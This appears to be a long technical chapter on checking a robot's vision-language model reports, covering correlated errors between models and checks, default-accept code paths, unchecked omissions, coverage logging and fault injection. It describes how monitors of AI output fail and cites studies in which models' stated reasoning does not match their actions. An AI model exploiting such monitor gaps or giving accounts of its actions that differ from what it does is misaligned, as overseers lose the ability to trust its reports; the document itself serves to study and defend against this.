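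Many of these items were ambiguous, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But ambiguity, measured by sorting items into three levels of human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Most of the dependence must have come from something else, unless the sentences that are hard for models are different from those people disagree about.

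Results on images are more relevant to a robot. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on questions about photographs and found an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between families. By a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the other models outvoted it. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between different architectures on college-level questions with pictures, so the correlation varies with the task.

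None of these studies compared a VLM's report with a gripper reading or a depth measurement. The correlations they found are a reasonable cause for caution about using one VLM to check another, but they provide little evidence about sensors that work differently.

### Two programs and one wrong definition

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a check that missed errors because its two programs shared a definition. Rovai's software compared two public catalogues of objects in space and counted seven kinds of discrepancy between them. One program computed each count from the source files, and another, written in a different language, computed it from a graph database. The software would publish the results only if both programs agreed. The programs agreed on all seven counts, but three of the counts were wrong.

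The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Both programs gave 932, but the best later estimate is 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and counted every other code as "in orbit", including the code for a spacecraft that had docked with another. For the Gemini 8 capsule, one catalogue's record ended with the docking and the other's with the landing. Both records were correct, but the programs counted them as a contradiction.

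Strictly speaking, only this error came from a shared definition. The other two wrong counts arose because the software had never loaded one of the catalogue's files and because Rovai had overlooked how one catalogue marks lost objects. Comparing the two programs couldn't reveal those errors either, since neither program had the missing information.

Rovai found the problem by reading the catalogue's documentation and breaking the unexplained cases down by status code. His first correction, 261, was also wrong because it counted every exploded or collided object as destroyed, although many were still in orbit. This error was visible only in the objects' later histories.

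As with robot claims, returning no verdict on unclear cases would have prevented most of the damage. If the original software had made no claim about codes that nobody had classified, it would have missed 12 of the 220 disagreements, but the later check confirmed all 208 that it would have counted.

Rovai also asked three Claude models, 75 times in all, to write a second, independent program for the faulty count. In 72 cases the new program again returned 932. Some prompts forbade shared code, and some included the catalogue's own definitions, but 29 of the 30 programs written with those definitions still returned 932. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the error, because it stopped at codes it had not classified. If a builder shows a coding model the existing test for "the mug is on the tray" and asks for an independent one, the model may write new code that uses the same definition.

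This is a single case, reported by the person who built the software, and the experiment used one task and one family of models, so it can't show how often shared definitions cause errors. But it shows that agreement between two well-written programs isn't evidence that a definition they both use is correct.

### Errors that affect several facts at once

The facts in a single robot report can also be wrong together. Poor light may make a VLM misjudge the mug, the tray and the drawer in the same picture. Software that multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts treats these errors as independent. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, tested how much harm this does. Their method, like the planning method described earlier, keeps a set of the most likely states whose combined probability reaches a target.

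For the controlled test, they proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 gave a probability to each fact in a scene, such as "the top shelf is clear", and the researchers adjusted these probabilities using labelled examples.
2. They selected a group of facts that one disturbance could affect together.
3. They defined a disturbance that occurs with a set probability, from 0% to 50%, and reverses every probability in the group, so that 90% becomes 10%.
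4. They gave the software the correct average probability of each fact, but not the information that the facts go wrong together.
5. The software treated the facts as independent and built a set with a target of 90%, which the researchers compared with the best set for the correlated case.

Because the average for each fact was correct, any remaining discrepancy came from assuming independence. In each of the three simulated environments, the average difference between the sets' true and calculated probabilities was at most 4.4 percentage points. The main drawback was that some sets were up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. The sets contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases, while the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%.

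That last figure exaggerates the effect of correlation. It comes from an environment where the best guess was right only 19% of the time even without a disturbance, and from the most extreme setting, in which the disturbance occurs half the time. Every fact in the affected group then has an average probability of 50%, so the software has nothing to base a guess on. The averages for the sets also hide some failures. In one household setting, only 27% of the sets reached the intended 90%.

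The test supports keeping several possible states when one disturbance may affect many facts, because correlated errors then mostly make the set of states larger. But the software received average error rates that already took the disturbance into account. The test doesn't cover cases where those averages are wrong, such as when a builder measures a robot's error rates in good light and the robot then works in bad light. Azran and Keren also varied the correlation artificially instead of measuring it in a real VLM, and they studied several facts from one model rather than a report and a separate check.

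### What a 99% overlap shows

A robot can work out where it is by comparing its camera image with stored images of known places, but a wrong match can corrupt its map. In *Breaking Déjà Vu*, Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models (VLMs) check such matches by judging whether the two images showed the same place. They compared the VLMs with five conventional checks, which score how similar the images, or small details in them, are and accept a match if the score is above a threshold. Conventional checks also accepted 99% of the false matches that the VLMs accepted.

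This overlap is evidence of shared errors only if it exceeds the share of all false matches that the conventional checks accept. A check that accepts every false match will also accept all those that the VLM accepts, whether or not their errors are related. On one set of city images, all five conventional checks accepted 99% to 100% of false matches when Waheed and colleagues chose the thresholds for the best balance between correct matches and accepted ones. With those thresholds, independent errors would produce an overlap of 99%.

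The researchers also tested a fixed threshold, at which the five checks accepted between 0% and 94% of the false matches on the same images. If the five checks erred independently, at least one of them would still accept about 98% of those matches. On a set of old and new photographs of Amsterdam, the same calculation gives only 62%, so a 99% overlap there would be good evidence of dependence. Waheed and colleagues don't state which threshold the 99% refers to or how many conventional checks had to accept a match, so we can't tell from that figure whether the errors are dependent.

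A more useful result from the same study is that the two best VLMs accepted 29% of the false matches on average, and 79% of all matches. The false matches were mistakes by the system under test, which had picked those images because they looked alike. The 29% therefore already includes any tendency of the VLM to fail where that system fails, so using it doesn't require assuming that their errors are independent. For the kitchen robot, the equivalent figure is how often the detector also reports a mug when the VLM has reported one that isn't there. The acceptance rate for false matches also depends on the scene. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12% of them in San Francisco but 59% in the city images with many repeated building features, which can mislead any method that compares appearances.

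### Choosing a check that fails differently

Each remedy removes some shared causes and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Kitchen example | Shared errors it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different physics | Finger opening instead of a second camera | Glare, dim light, misleading appearance | Wrong definitions, old data, claims the sensor can't test |
| Different training data | Detector trained on pictures of this kitchen | Mistakes learned from the same photographs | Faults in the image, scenes missing from both sets |
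| Different definitions | A second person writes the test for "on" from the needs of the next movement | Wrong limits, missing conditions | Sensor errors, mistakes in the task description |
| New viewpoint | Camera moves 40 cm to the side | Hidden parts, reflections, objects that only appear to touch | Wrong calibration, training and definitions |

Checking a report with a sensor that uses different physics usually helps most, provided the two sensors fail for different reasons. A colour camera and a depth camera both measure light, so both can fail to detect a drinking glass properly. The wrist sensor measures the weight of a glass just as well as the weight of a mug. A pressure mat on the floor can check the claim that nobody is near the arm even when glare blinds the cameras, but it can't detect somebody leaning in from outside its edge.

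Changing the model brings a smaller gain. If two VLMs are each wrong 10% of the time, Bugaud's correlations imply that both are wrong in 7.0% of cases when they come from the same family and 5.8% when they don't. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge product data, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At the same error rates, both models would be wrong in 5.8% of cases within a family and 4.1% between families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

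*Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the visual encoder can also change which mistakes a VLM makes. But *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 84% of errors by the VLM LLaVA and 70% of errors by Qwen, the encoder had captured the necessary evidence and the rest of the model failed to use it, so a better encoder would not directly fix those errors.

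VLMs also tend to be insensitive to the same pictures. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the answer probabilities of six VLMs changed. Pictures that had little effect on one model tended to have little effect on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was somewhat higher within a model family, but the pattern also held between models with different encoders. In a group of pictures where blurring hardly affected one of the models, a simple classifier could detect the blur from each encoder's output 72% to 79% of the time, but the models changed their answers only 2% to 11% of the time. If two VLMs both rely on learned expectations when a drawer is hard to see, their agreement that it is closed is weak evidence that it is.

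Repeating a check on the same scene has a similar weakness. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied programs that marked eight answers to the same mathematics problem. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight marks gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin points out that the problem's difficulty alone could produce such a correlation. A difficult scene could probably have the same effect on checks that use repeated pictures from a camera that hasn't moved.

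Moving the camera helps when it turns a hard scene into an easy one. In the example with one hard scene in five, suppose a better view makes half of the hard scenes easy for both the VLM and its check. If both use the new picture, the share of scenes in which both are wrong falls from 3.25% to about 1.7%. But if a scene is hard because the mug is made of glass, it can still be hard after the robot drives around the counter.

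A less accurate check can be the better choice if its errors are independent of the report's. Suppose the report is wrong 10% of the time. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time, with errors that correlate with the report's at *r* = 0.5, makes the same mistake as the report in 3.8% of cases. A simple weight test that is wrong 20% of the time, but independently, makes the same mistake in only 2%. However, the weight test contradicts a correct report in 18% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the detector. These extra false alarms are worthwhile if each one requires only a second look and an accepted error breaks a glass, but not if a person has to come to the kitchen for every alarm.

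### The beta factor

Safety engineers call an event that disables several redundant parts at once a common-cause failure. A flood that stops both the main pump and its backup is an example. A simple way to allow for such events is the beta factor, *β*, the share of one part's failures whose cause also makes the other part fail. If each of two similar parts fails with probability *p*, then both fail with a probability of about

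*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

Suppose each part fails 1% of the time and *β* is 10%. If failures were independent, both parts would fail together 0.01% of the time, but the formula gives about 0.108%, almost all of it from the common cause. Adding a third part of the same kind lowers the figure only to about 0.1%, because the model assumes the common cause disables all three. When common causes account for most joint failures, reducing *β* is much more effective than adding another copy.

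The international safety standard IEC 61508 contains a checklist for estimating *β*. Engineers give a system points for measures such as physically separating the channels, using different technologies and training the maintenance staff. A higher score means a lower *β*, and the values for pairs of sensors range from 1% to 10%.

Those values would be far too optimistic for two VLMs. When two channels have the same small error rate, *β* and *r* are nearly equal. With error rates of 10%, an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to a *β* of about 32%, and Bugaud's correlations between VLMs were higher than 0.3. A builder should therefore not apply a *β* of 5% from a hardware calculation to a VLM and a second VLM that checks it.

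The beta factor also can't represent every shared error. Engineers use it for failures that occur at random during operation, such as a broken cable or an overheated sensor. A wrong definition of "on" is present from the start and produces the same error whenever the mug is in a certain position. Safety standards deal with such design faults mainly through reviews, testing and separate development, since a failure rate describes them poorly.

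Before estimating any number, engineers list what the redundant channels have in common. Rovai's software could have produced part of this list automatically, because both programs imported their definitions from the same file. For "the red mug is on the tray", the VLM and the depth test may share a camera mount, a clock, the name "red mug" and the limit for the gap between mug and tray. Each shared item needs a test that doesn't depend on it. A marker at a measured position on the counter can expose a calibration error, and a clock outside the camera can reveal a frozen image. A person can hold a mug 3 cm above the tray to find out whether the VLM and the depth test both accept it as being on the tray.

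## Statements that pass without a check

A false statement can pass because the report and the check share an error, or because no check examined it, and the two cases look the same in a carelessly kept log. The kitchen report contains about ten claims. If the software tests four of them, finds no contradiction and stores "report passed", that entry is identical to one for a report with ten supported claims.

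The missing number is check coverage, the share of a report's claims that any check examined, which is 40% here. Calculating it requires a log with a line for each claim that gives the channel, the time of the measurement and the verdict. A claim whose line names no channel should not count as checked, even if its verdict is "supported".

### Defaults that accept

Any check can fail to return an answer, for example because a server is offline or a model outputs a refusal. What happens to the claim may then depend on a single line of code.

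In their place-recognition audit, Waheed and colleagues prompt the VLM to assume that two images show different places unless there is strong evidence that they match. But if the VLM refuses to answer or gives an invalid answer, the software accepts the match. They don't report how often this happened, so the VLM may never have judged some of the accepted false matches.

In the version of Woodpecker that Zhao and colleagues built for their comparison, a detector searches for each object in the description, and the software skips any object for which the detector returns no box. The next stage writes statements only about detected objects, so if the VLM has invented a mug, the final stage receives no evidence about mugs. The model there is prompted to drop unsupported assertions, so it may still remove the mug, but only if it treats the missing statement as a warning. This omission may have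 contributed to Woodpecker's poor result in their test, although Zhao and colleagues did not examine that. It would be safer to report failed searches to the final stage too.

A limit on the number of corrections can also let false claims through. Zhao and colleagues' own method scores every claim for risk but repairs only a fixed share in each round. If that share is 20% and four of ten claims are false, the first round repairs two claims and leaves at least two false ones.

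The table compares three ways to treat a missing answer from a hypothetical check. The check returns no answer for 8% of claims, whether true or false. When it does answer, it accepts 10% of false claims and 95% of true ones.

| Missing answer | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims marked unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 17.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Reject | 9.2% | 87.4% | 0% |
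| Mark as unchecked | 9.2% | 87.4% | 8% |

Accepting unchecked claims by default nearly doubles the false acceptance rate. Rejecting them and marking them as unchecked both result in the same accepted claims, but a rejection wrongly suggests that the VLM made an error when it was the check that failed. Marking them separately lets the robot send them to another sensor and lets the builder see how often the check fails.

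The choice of default matters most during an outage. If the checking server is offline for an hour, a robot that accepts by default lets every false claim through, and its log records no contradictions for that hour. Signs that claims are passing unchecked include a sudden rise in the acceptance rate, verdicts without a measurement time, and verdicts that arrive in a few milliseconds from a model that normally takes a second.

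Excluding unresolved claims can also distort accuracy figures. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a VLM judge the reasoning that robot models write before they act, and they excluded claims that the judge could not resolve from the images. If the judge could resolve only 60 of 100 claims, a score of 90% would mean 54 correct, 6 incorrect and 40 unknown.

### What the report leaves out

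A checker that starts from the report's claims cannot detect a hazard that the report doesn't mention. If a knife is lying beside the mug and the VLM omits it, every claim in the report can still be true and pass its check.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions in models that write out their reasoning while driving a simulated car. Each scene contained one critical feature, such as a pedestrian in the car's lane, and three language models voted on whether the text mentioned it. When the pedestrian was 10 to 20 m away, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian in 25% of cases, and the text from two versions of Alpamayo did so in about 75%. The Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads, so they might do better outside the simulator.

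The task may also contribute to omissions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that omit safety-critical signals when given a task, although they could otherwise report them. A builder can try a second VLM call that doesn't mention the mug and asks only what in the picture could cause harm.

Another remedy is to compare in the reverse direction, from detected objects back to the report:

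1. A detector searches the picture for a list of hazards, such as people, knives, broken glass and spills.
2. A program looks for a claim in the report that mentions each detected object, allowing for different names.
3. If there is no such claim, the program tests whether the object matters, for example whether it is within 30 cm of the arm's planned path.
4. If it does matter, the robot looks again or adds the object to the report.

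Without the third step, the comparison would flag every plate and tap that the VLM reasonably left out. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Alpamayo models are similarly selective. At medium range, the two versions mentioned a stopped car that was not blocking the road in 57% and 72% of cases, because the car had moved to the side of the view and no longer mattered. ORION mentioned nearly all of these cars, though it missed most pedestrians at that distance.

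Even with a relevance test, false alarms are common. Suppose the detector searches for 20 kinds of hazard and falsely detects each kind in 2% of pictures. If these errors are independent, it makes at least one false detection in 33% of pictures. Suppose also that one report in a hundred omits a real hazard and that the detector finds 90% of those hazards. In 1,000 reports, the comparison finds 9 of the 10 omitted hazards and raises about 330 false alarms. If the robot takes two seconds to check each false alarm, it spends 11 minutes on them. A person who has to respond to each one will probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Limiting the list to the five hazards that matter most for the next movement reduces the false alarms to about 95, but the comparison then misses anything outside those five.

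The presence of a dangerous object is also a crude test for danger. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies a laboratory picture as hazardous because it shows a biohazardous waste container. The hazard would be storing the waste improperly. Similarly, a knife in a knife block shouldn't stop a kitchen robot.

The reverse comparison also misses hazards caused by the absence of something. *Absence is Presence* (2026) describes a foggy motorway scene in which some models correctly reported the poor visibility and the lack of streetlights, but not that a car's headlights were off or that the road had no guardrails. A detector can't draw a box around a missing guardrail, so the software needs a list of what should be there. For the kitchen, that list might include the guard on a slicer and the lid on a pot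 of hot oil.

In the log, omissions appear as detections that no claim refers to. If the detector found a knife in 40 pictures last week and none of the reports on those pictures mentioned one, either the VLM is omitting knives or the detector is mistaking something else for a knife. Looking at a few of the pictures can show which.

### "Nobody is near the arm"

To support the claim "nobody is near the arm", the robot needs a detector that finds people and cameras that cover the places where they could be. Let *π* be the probability that someone is in the zone before the check, *d* the share of visible people that the detector finds, and *c* the share of the floor that the cameras cover. If people are equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, and ignoring false alarms, the probability that someone is there after no detection is

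*π*(1 − *cd*) / (*π*(1 − *cd*) + 1 − *π*).

Suppose someone is in the zone in 2% of checks, the detector finds 95% of visible people, and the cameras cover 70% of the floor. In 10,000 checks, 200 people are present and the detector finds 133 of them. Of the other 67, 60 are outside the cameras' view and 7 are in view but missed. The detector finds nobody in 9,867 checks, but someone is present in 67 of those, or about 0.7%. If a robot starts 1,000 movements a day after such a result, someone will be in the zone for about seven of them.

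| Floor covered | Visible people found | Chance that someone is there after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.68% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.61% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 95% | 0.10% |

A perfect detector would hardly reduce the risk, because most of the undetected people are where no camera can see them. Taking more pictures from the same positions doesn't help much either, since the risk can't fall below 0.61%. Adding a sensor for the uncovered area reduces the risk much more, to 0.19% even if the sensor finds only 80% of the people there.

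People are rarely spread evenly over a floor. If the door is behind the arm and half the people in the zone stand in the uncovered 30%, the risk after no detection rises to 1.1%.

Camera coverage also changes from moment to moment, because the robot's arm, an open cupboard door or a trolley can block the view. The software can divide the zone into small cells and count a cell as covered only if the current depth image shows a clear line of sight to it. It should log the percentage of cells covered with every "nobody detected" result. If that percentage is missing from the log, or never changes while the arm crosses the image, the software is probably treating "nobody detected" as "nobody there". The same applies to the claims "the drawer is empty" and "there are no spills".

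### Accounts of what happened

Claims about the past can go unchecked because the robot didn't keep the data, or because the model that writes the account never received data from the decisive moment. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes RONAR, an early narration system for a home robot. It uses colour and depth images, the robot's joint positions, and the steps of its task plan. GPT-4o turns these into written summaries, and then into a short alert, a plain account, or a detailed text with measurements for debugging.

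The robot records far more than a model can usefully read, so RONAR selects moments when the camera image, the joints or the plan changes. Wang and colleagues tested this selection on 70 recorded demonstrations, which averaged about 1,018 frames each and contained 76 failures in total. With the best combination of data sources, selecting about 251 frames per demonstration captured 74% of the failures, and selecting 19 captured 62%. When a failure falls between the selected frames, the language model has to infer what happened from the frames before and after.

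RONAR also gives the language model all its earlier narrations, so that it doesn't repeat itself. If one of them wrongly states that the cup is in the gripper, later narrations may build on that mistake.

In one study, 24 participants rated how natural, informative and coherent the narrations from RONAR and REFLECT were. RONAR scored 4.5 out of 5 overall, and REFLECT scored 2.8. These ratings don't measure accuracy, because a fluent account of something that never happened could also score well.

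A program can find gaps in such an account by comparing the time of each past event with the times of the stored readings. It should give no verdict on "The mug slipped at 14:03" if the robot kept no force data from that minute. Checking a claim about the cause takes more than readings from the right time, as the earlier friction calculation shows.

### Stated intentions and reasons

Some vision-language-action models write down what they see and what they intend to do before they move. A user may take this text as a reliable account of what the robot does. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plan is to pick up a can of soup but the arm grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the plans were reliable, and most failures came from the movements. The paper's system therefore generates several movements, simulates each one, and has a vision-language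 model choose the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This works only if the simulation predicts the outcomes correctly.

Karnik and colleagues counted how often a simulated arm did what its model, DeepThinkVLA, had written. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. In the next ten control steps, the fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, for example if the gripper was already closed or had not yet reached the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

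The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning in 100 simulated attempts. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These results give no sign that the text helped, though the sample is too small to rule out differences of up to about ten percentage points. In a larger test, correcting the reasoning as the model wrote it raised the accuracy of claims about what the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed at about 78%.

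Other models respond more to their own text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on an empty road, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 m less than usual in six seconds. They consider this an upper bound on the text's effect, because the unfamiliar simulator probably made the model rely less on its cameras. Karnik and colleagues reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult driving scenes by correcting Alpamayo's reasoning.

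| Model | Does the text agree with the action? | Does changing the text change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | Rarely, for grasping and releasing | Yes, but not in the direction the text indicates |
| ORION | Usually, in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the scene | Yes, but shuffling the words has the same effect |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | In 13% to 100% of cases depending on the scene | Yes, in the direction the text indicates |

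Agreement between a model's text and its actions is not enough to establish that the text gives the reason for them. ORION's text and actions usually matched, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the meaning of the text did not cause the car to brake. They took a text that had made the car brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. It shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81%. The word "depicts", repeated many times, had an even stronger effect.

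Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested the steps between the scene and the car's planned path. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the description matched the scene, whether the justification followed from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre followed from the justification, and whether the path matched both the manoeuvre and the justification. All five comparisons succeeded in 27.7% of cases for the original model and in 61.4% after training that rewarded consistency. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges in about 87% to 95% of cases. Foutter and colleagues point out that even a fully consistent text may not describe how the model chose its path. In one of their edited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5, whose text usually affects its actions, wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but planned a path in which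 the car did not slow down.

A robot builder can treat a stated intention as a prediction with a deadline. If the robot says "I will release the mug," the gripper's opening should grow by more than 2 mm within, say, one second, which the gripper's own sensor can check. This tests whether the robot did what it announced, but not why. To test the reason, the builder has to change the text and see whether the action changes accordingly, which requires a simulator or a safe test area. In systems where a separate network moves the arm, the VLM is explaining a path it didn't calculate, so its reasons should get no verdict unless such a test supports them.

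### When one checked sentence makes the next look checked

Suppose a person reads "My gripper is empty", marked as supported, followed by "My first attempt failed because the mug was slippery". The first sentence makes the VLM seem reliable, so the reader may believe the second as well.

Confirming one claim in a report justifies some extra trust in the others. Suppose half of a VLM's reports come from good camera views, where 95% of claims are true, and half from poor views, where 60% are true. Overall, 77.5% of claims are true. If a check confirms one claim in a report, the view was probably good, and the probability that another claim in the same report is true rises to 81%. A reader who treats the second claim as checked will put its probability of being true close to 100%.

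Foutter and colleagues' results also suggest that correct statements tend to occur together. If the original model's five comparisons had succeeded independently, only about 8% of cases would have passed all five, but 27.7% did. Part of the difference arises because two of the comparisons involve the same path. Success in one comparison could still be weak evidence of success in another, since the manoeuvre followed from the justification in 95% of cases but the description matched the scene in only 48%.

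The easiest claims to confirm may also be those that least need checking. In Karnik and colleagues' test of DeepThinkVLA, 94% of claims about an object's identity were correct before any intervention, but only 69% of claims about whether the robot was holding it were correct. A detector that confirms an object is a pot adds little evidence that the gripper is holding it.

Software, like a reader, can credit an unchecked claim because another claim about the same object was confirmed. Zhao and colleagues' method gives each claim a support score based on how well it matches a list of facts from the image. A claim with no good match can instead receive the score of another claim about the same object, multiplied by a fixed factor. This keeps true claims from scoring too low when the list is incomplete. With a factor of 0.8, a fully supported "the mug is red" gives "the mug is on the tray" a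 score of 0.8, even if the list contains nothing about the mug's position. If the list places the mug on the counter, a separate conflict score can still expose the error.

Borrowed support appears in a log when several claims share one measurement that can test only one of them. For example, "the mug was slippery" might be marked as supported when the only evidence is the mug's current position. A program can catch many such entries by checking each line against the earlier table, which lists the channels that can test each claim.

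How much a checked sentence affects trust in the next one probably depends on the display and the reader. Wang and colleagues' user studies measured how people rated narrations and how well they could identify failures with them, but not this effect. A builder can test it by showing one group only the unchecked explanation and another group the same explanation after two supported sentences, then asking both groups how likely the explanation is to be true. If the second group's average is 20 points higher when the robot's records justify a difference of only four, the display should separate the explanation more clearly from the checked sentences.

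## Testing the checks before relying on them

A check's error rates depend on its threshold, the robot's cameras, the objects in the room and the mistakes the robot's VLM tends to make. Published figures can help a builder choose which check to try, but the builder has to measure its error rates on the robot's own reports.

### The procedure

1. Save the reports that the robot writes in ordinary work, together with the images and readings from the same moment.
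2. Label each claim true or false from a source that neither the VLM nor the check uses. For example, a person can look at the tray and measure the drawer's gap with a ruler.
3. Choose the threshold on one part of the data and then leave it alone. All claims from one attempt belong in the same part, so that near-copies can't leak into the test.
4. On the rest of the data, count false acceptances, false rejections and check coverage for each type of claim.
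5. Count how often the report and the check are wrong together.
6. Break each channel on purpose, first alone and then together with others.
7. Repeat the test when any part of the system changes.

*ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated music, handles thresholds and missing answers well. It uses calibration data to find the threshold that catches the most AI-generated tracks while flagging at most 5% of the others, then applies that threshold unchanged to the test tracks. Tracks that a detector fails to process stay in the total. If a robot builder drops the cases that a check fails to process, a check that crashes on difficult pictures will look better than it is.

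Labelling errors can badly distort the false acceptance rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and the person labelling them marks 1% of the true ones, or 9 claims, as false. A check that accepts 95% of true claims will typically accept 8 or 9 of these. Even if it rejects all 100 claims that are false, its measured false acceptance rate will be about 8%. A second person should therefore re-examine every apparent false acceptance, along with a random sample of the other claims.

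Reporting results separately for each type of claim matters because the same method can work well on one and badly on another. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, trained programs on force and motion data to recognise unusual attempts. The programs worked well for plugging in cables and driving screws, but in polishing they reliably detected only severe failures.

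### Measuring at the threshold the robot will use

Many papers summarise a check with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means every true claim scores higher than every false one.

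This invented check gives each claim a score between 0 and 1:

| Score | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 90 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 9 | 85 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 | 8 |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

If claims in the same row count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.93, which is high, but it doesn't depend on the threshold the robot uses to accept claims. If the robot accepts every score of at least 0.5, it accepts 98 of the 100 false claims. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts only 5 false claims but rejects 10 true ones.

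The accuracy of real detectors can also depend heavily on the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector that uses the internal signals of the network that moves the arm. The same detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 0.89 with a threshold that varied over the course of an attempt. Both results are for the control program π0 on tasks missing from the detector's training data.

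An overall AUROC can also hide poor detection of one kind of failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a model that scores robot attempts from video, on a simulated task of opening the middle drawer. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, close to chance, for separating successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC averages the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is. Only about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, so the easier failures determined most of the result.

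### How many claims to test

If a check accepts a share *p* of false claims, the chance that it accepts none of *n* independent false claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this chance is 4.9%, so accepting none of 300 false claims supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting the same rate takes 473 false claims if the check accepts one of them, and 628 if it accepts two. The builder should choose the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the check appear better than it is.

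The target of 300 false claims applies to each type of claim separately. If one in ten reports of an empty gripper is false, finding 300 false ones takes about 3,000 such reports, or a month for a robot that writes 100 a day. It makes sense to start with the claims that permit a movement and accept wider uncertainty for the rest.

Claims from the same attempt are not independent. Suppose the 300 false claims come from 60 attempts, five from each, and the check's errors within an attempt have a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, they count as only 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent claims. Zero false acceptances is then evidence only that the false acceptance rate is below 3%.

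Tests on real robots are often much smaller. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a physical robot reached an AUROC of 0.84, but the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00. The training data included at most 14 failures per task. A check that catches 14 out of 14 failures could still miss up to 19% of failures in the long run.

### Counting joint errors

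Suppose the builder labels 1,000 claims and obtains these counts:

| | Check right | Check wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Report wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, the VLM and the check would both be wrong on 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 8 claims. The count would usually fall between 3 and 13 by chance, so a count of 30 is strong evidence of dependence. It corresponds to a correlation *r* of 0.27. The check accepts 30% of the VLM's false claims, although its overall error rate is 8%.

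These counts do not show the cause. The report and the check may share a camera or a definition, or the check may accept 30% of all false claims, whatever their source. The builder can distinguish these explanations by giving the check false claims that the VLM did not make, such as "my gripper is empty" while the gripper is holding a sponge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, tests its own checking program similarly, by altering correct answers so that the researchers know whether each one is still valid. If the kitchen robot's check accepts 8% of the invented false claims but 30% of the VLM's own, the VLM tends to err where the check is weak. This comparison is fair only if the invented claims are about equally hard to judge.

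Invented claims are also a cheap way to increase the sample for false acceptances, but they can't replace the VLM's own mistakes.

### Breaking the channels on purpose

A robot may work for a month without a camera failure, so a builder has to cause failures deliberately to test the checks, which is called fault injection. The arm should move slowly in a closed-off area during these tests, because some faults will make it behave unpredictably.

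| Fault | How to cause it | What a sound arrangement should report |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Put a cap on the camera | No verdict on claims that need this camera; the gripper check still works |
| Frozen frame | Repeat the last image while someone moves the mug | No verdict once the image is too old |
| Shifted calibration | Turn the camera by half a degree | No verdict on claims that combine camera and joint positions |
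| Moved object | Take the mug off the tray after the report | "Mug on tray" contradicted after a new look |
| Outdated graph | Open the drawer while the robot faces the sink | No verdict on "drawer closed" until a new measurement contradicts it |
| Sensor delay | Delay the gripper readings by two seconds | No verdict from readings taken before the last gripper command |

The builder should first inject each fault into one channel to see whether the others still give the right verdict. The builder should then inject the same fault into both the report and the check. For example, if the VLM and the person detector both receive a frozen image, the correct output is "no verdict", even if they agree.

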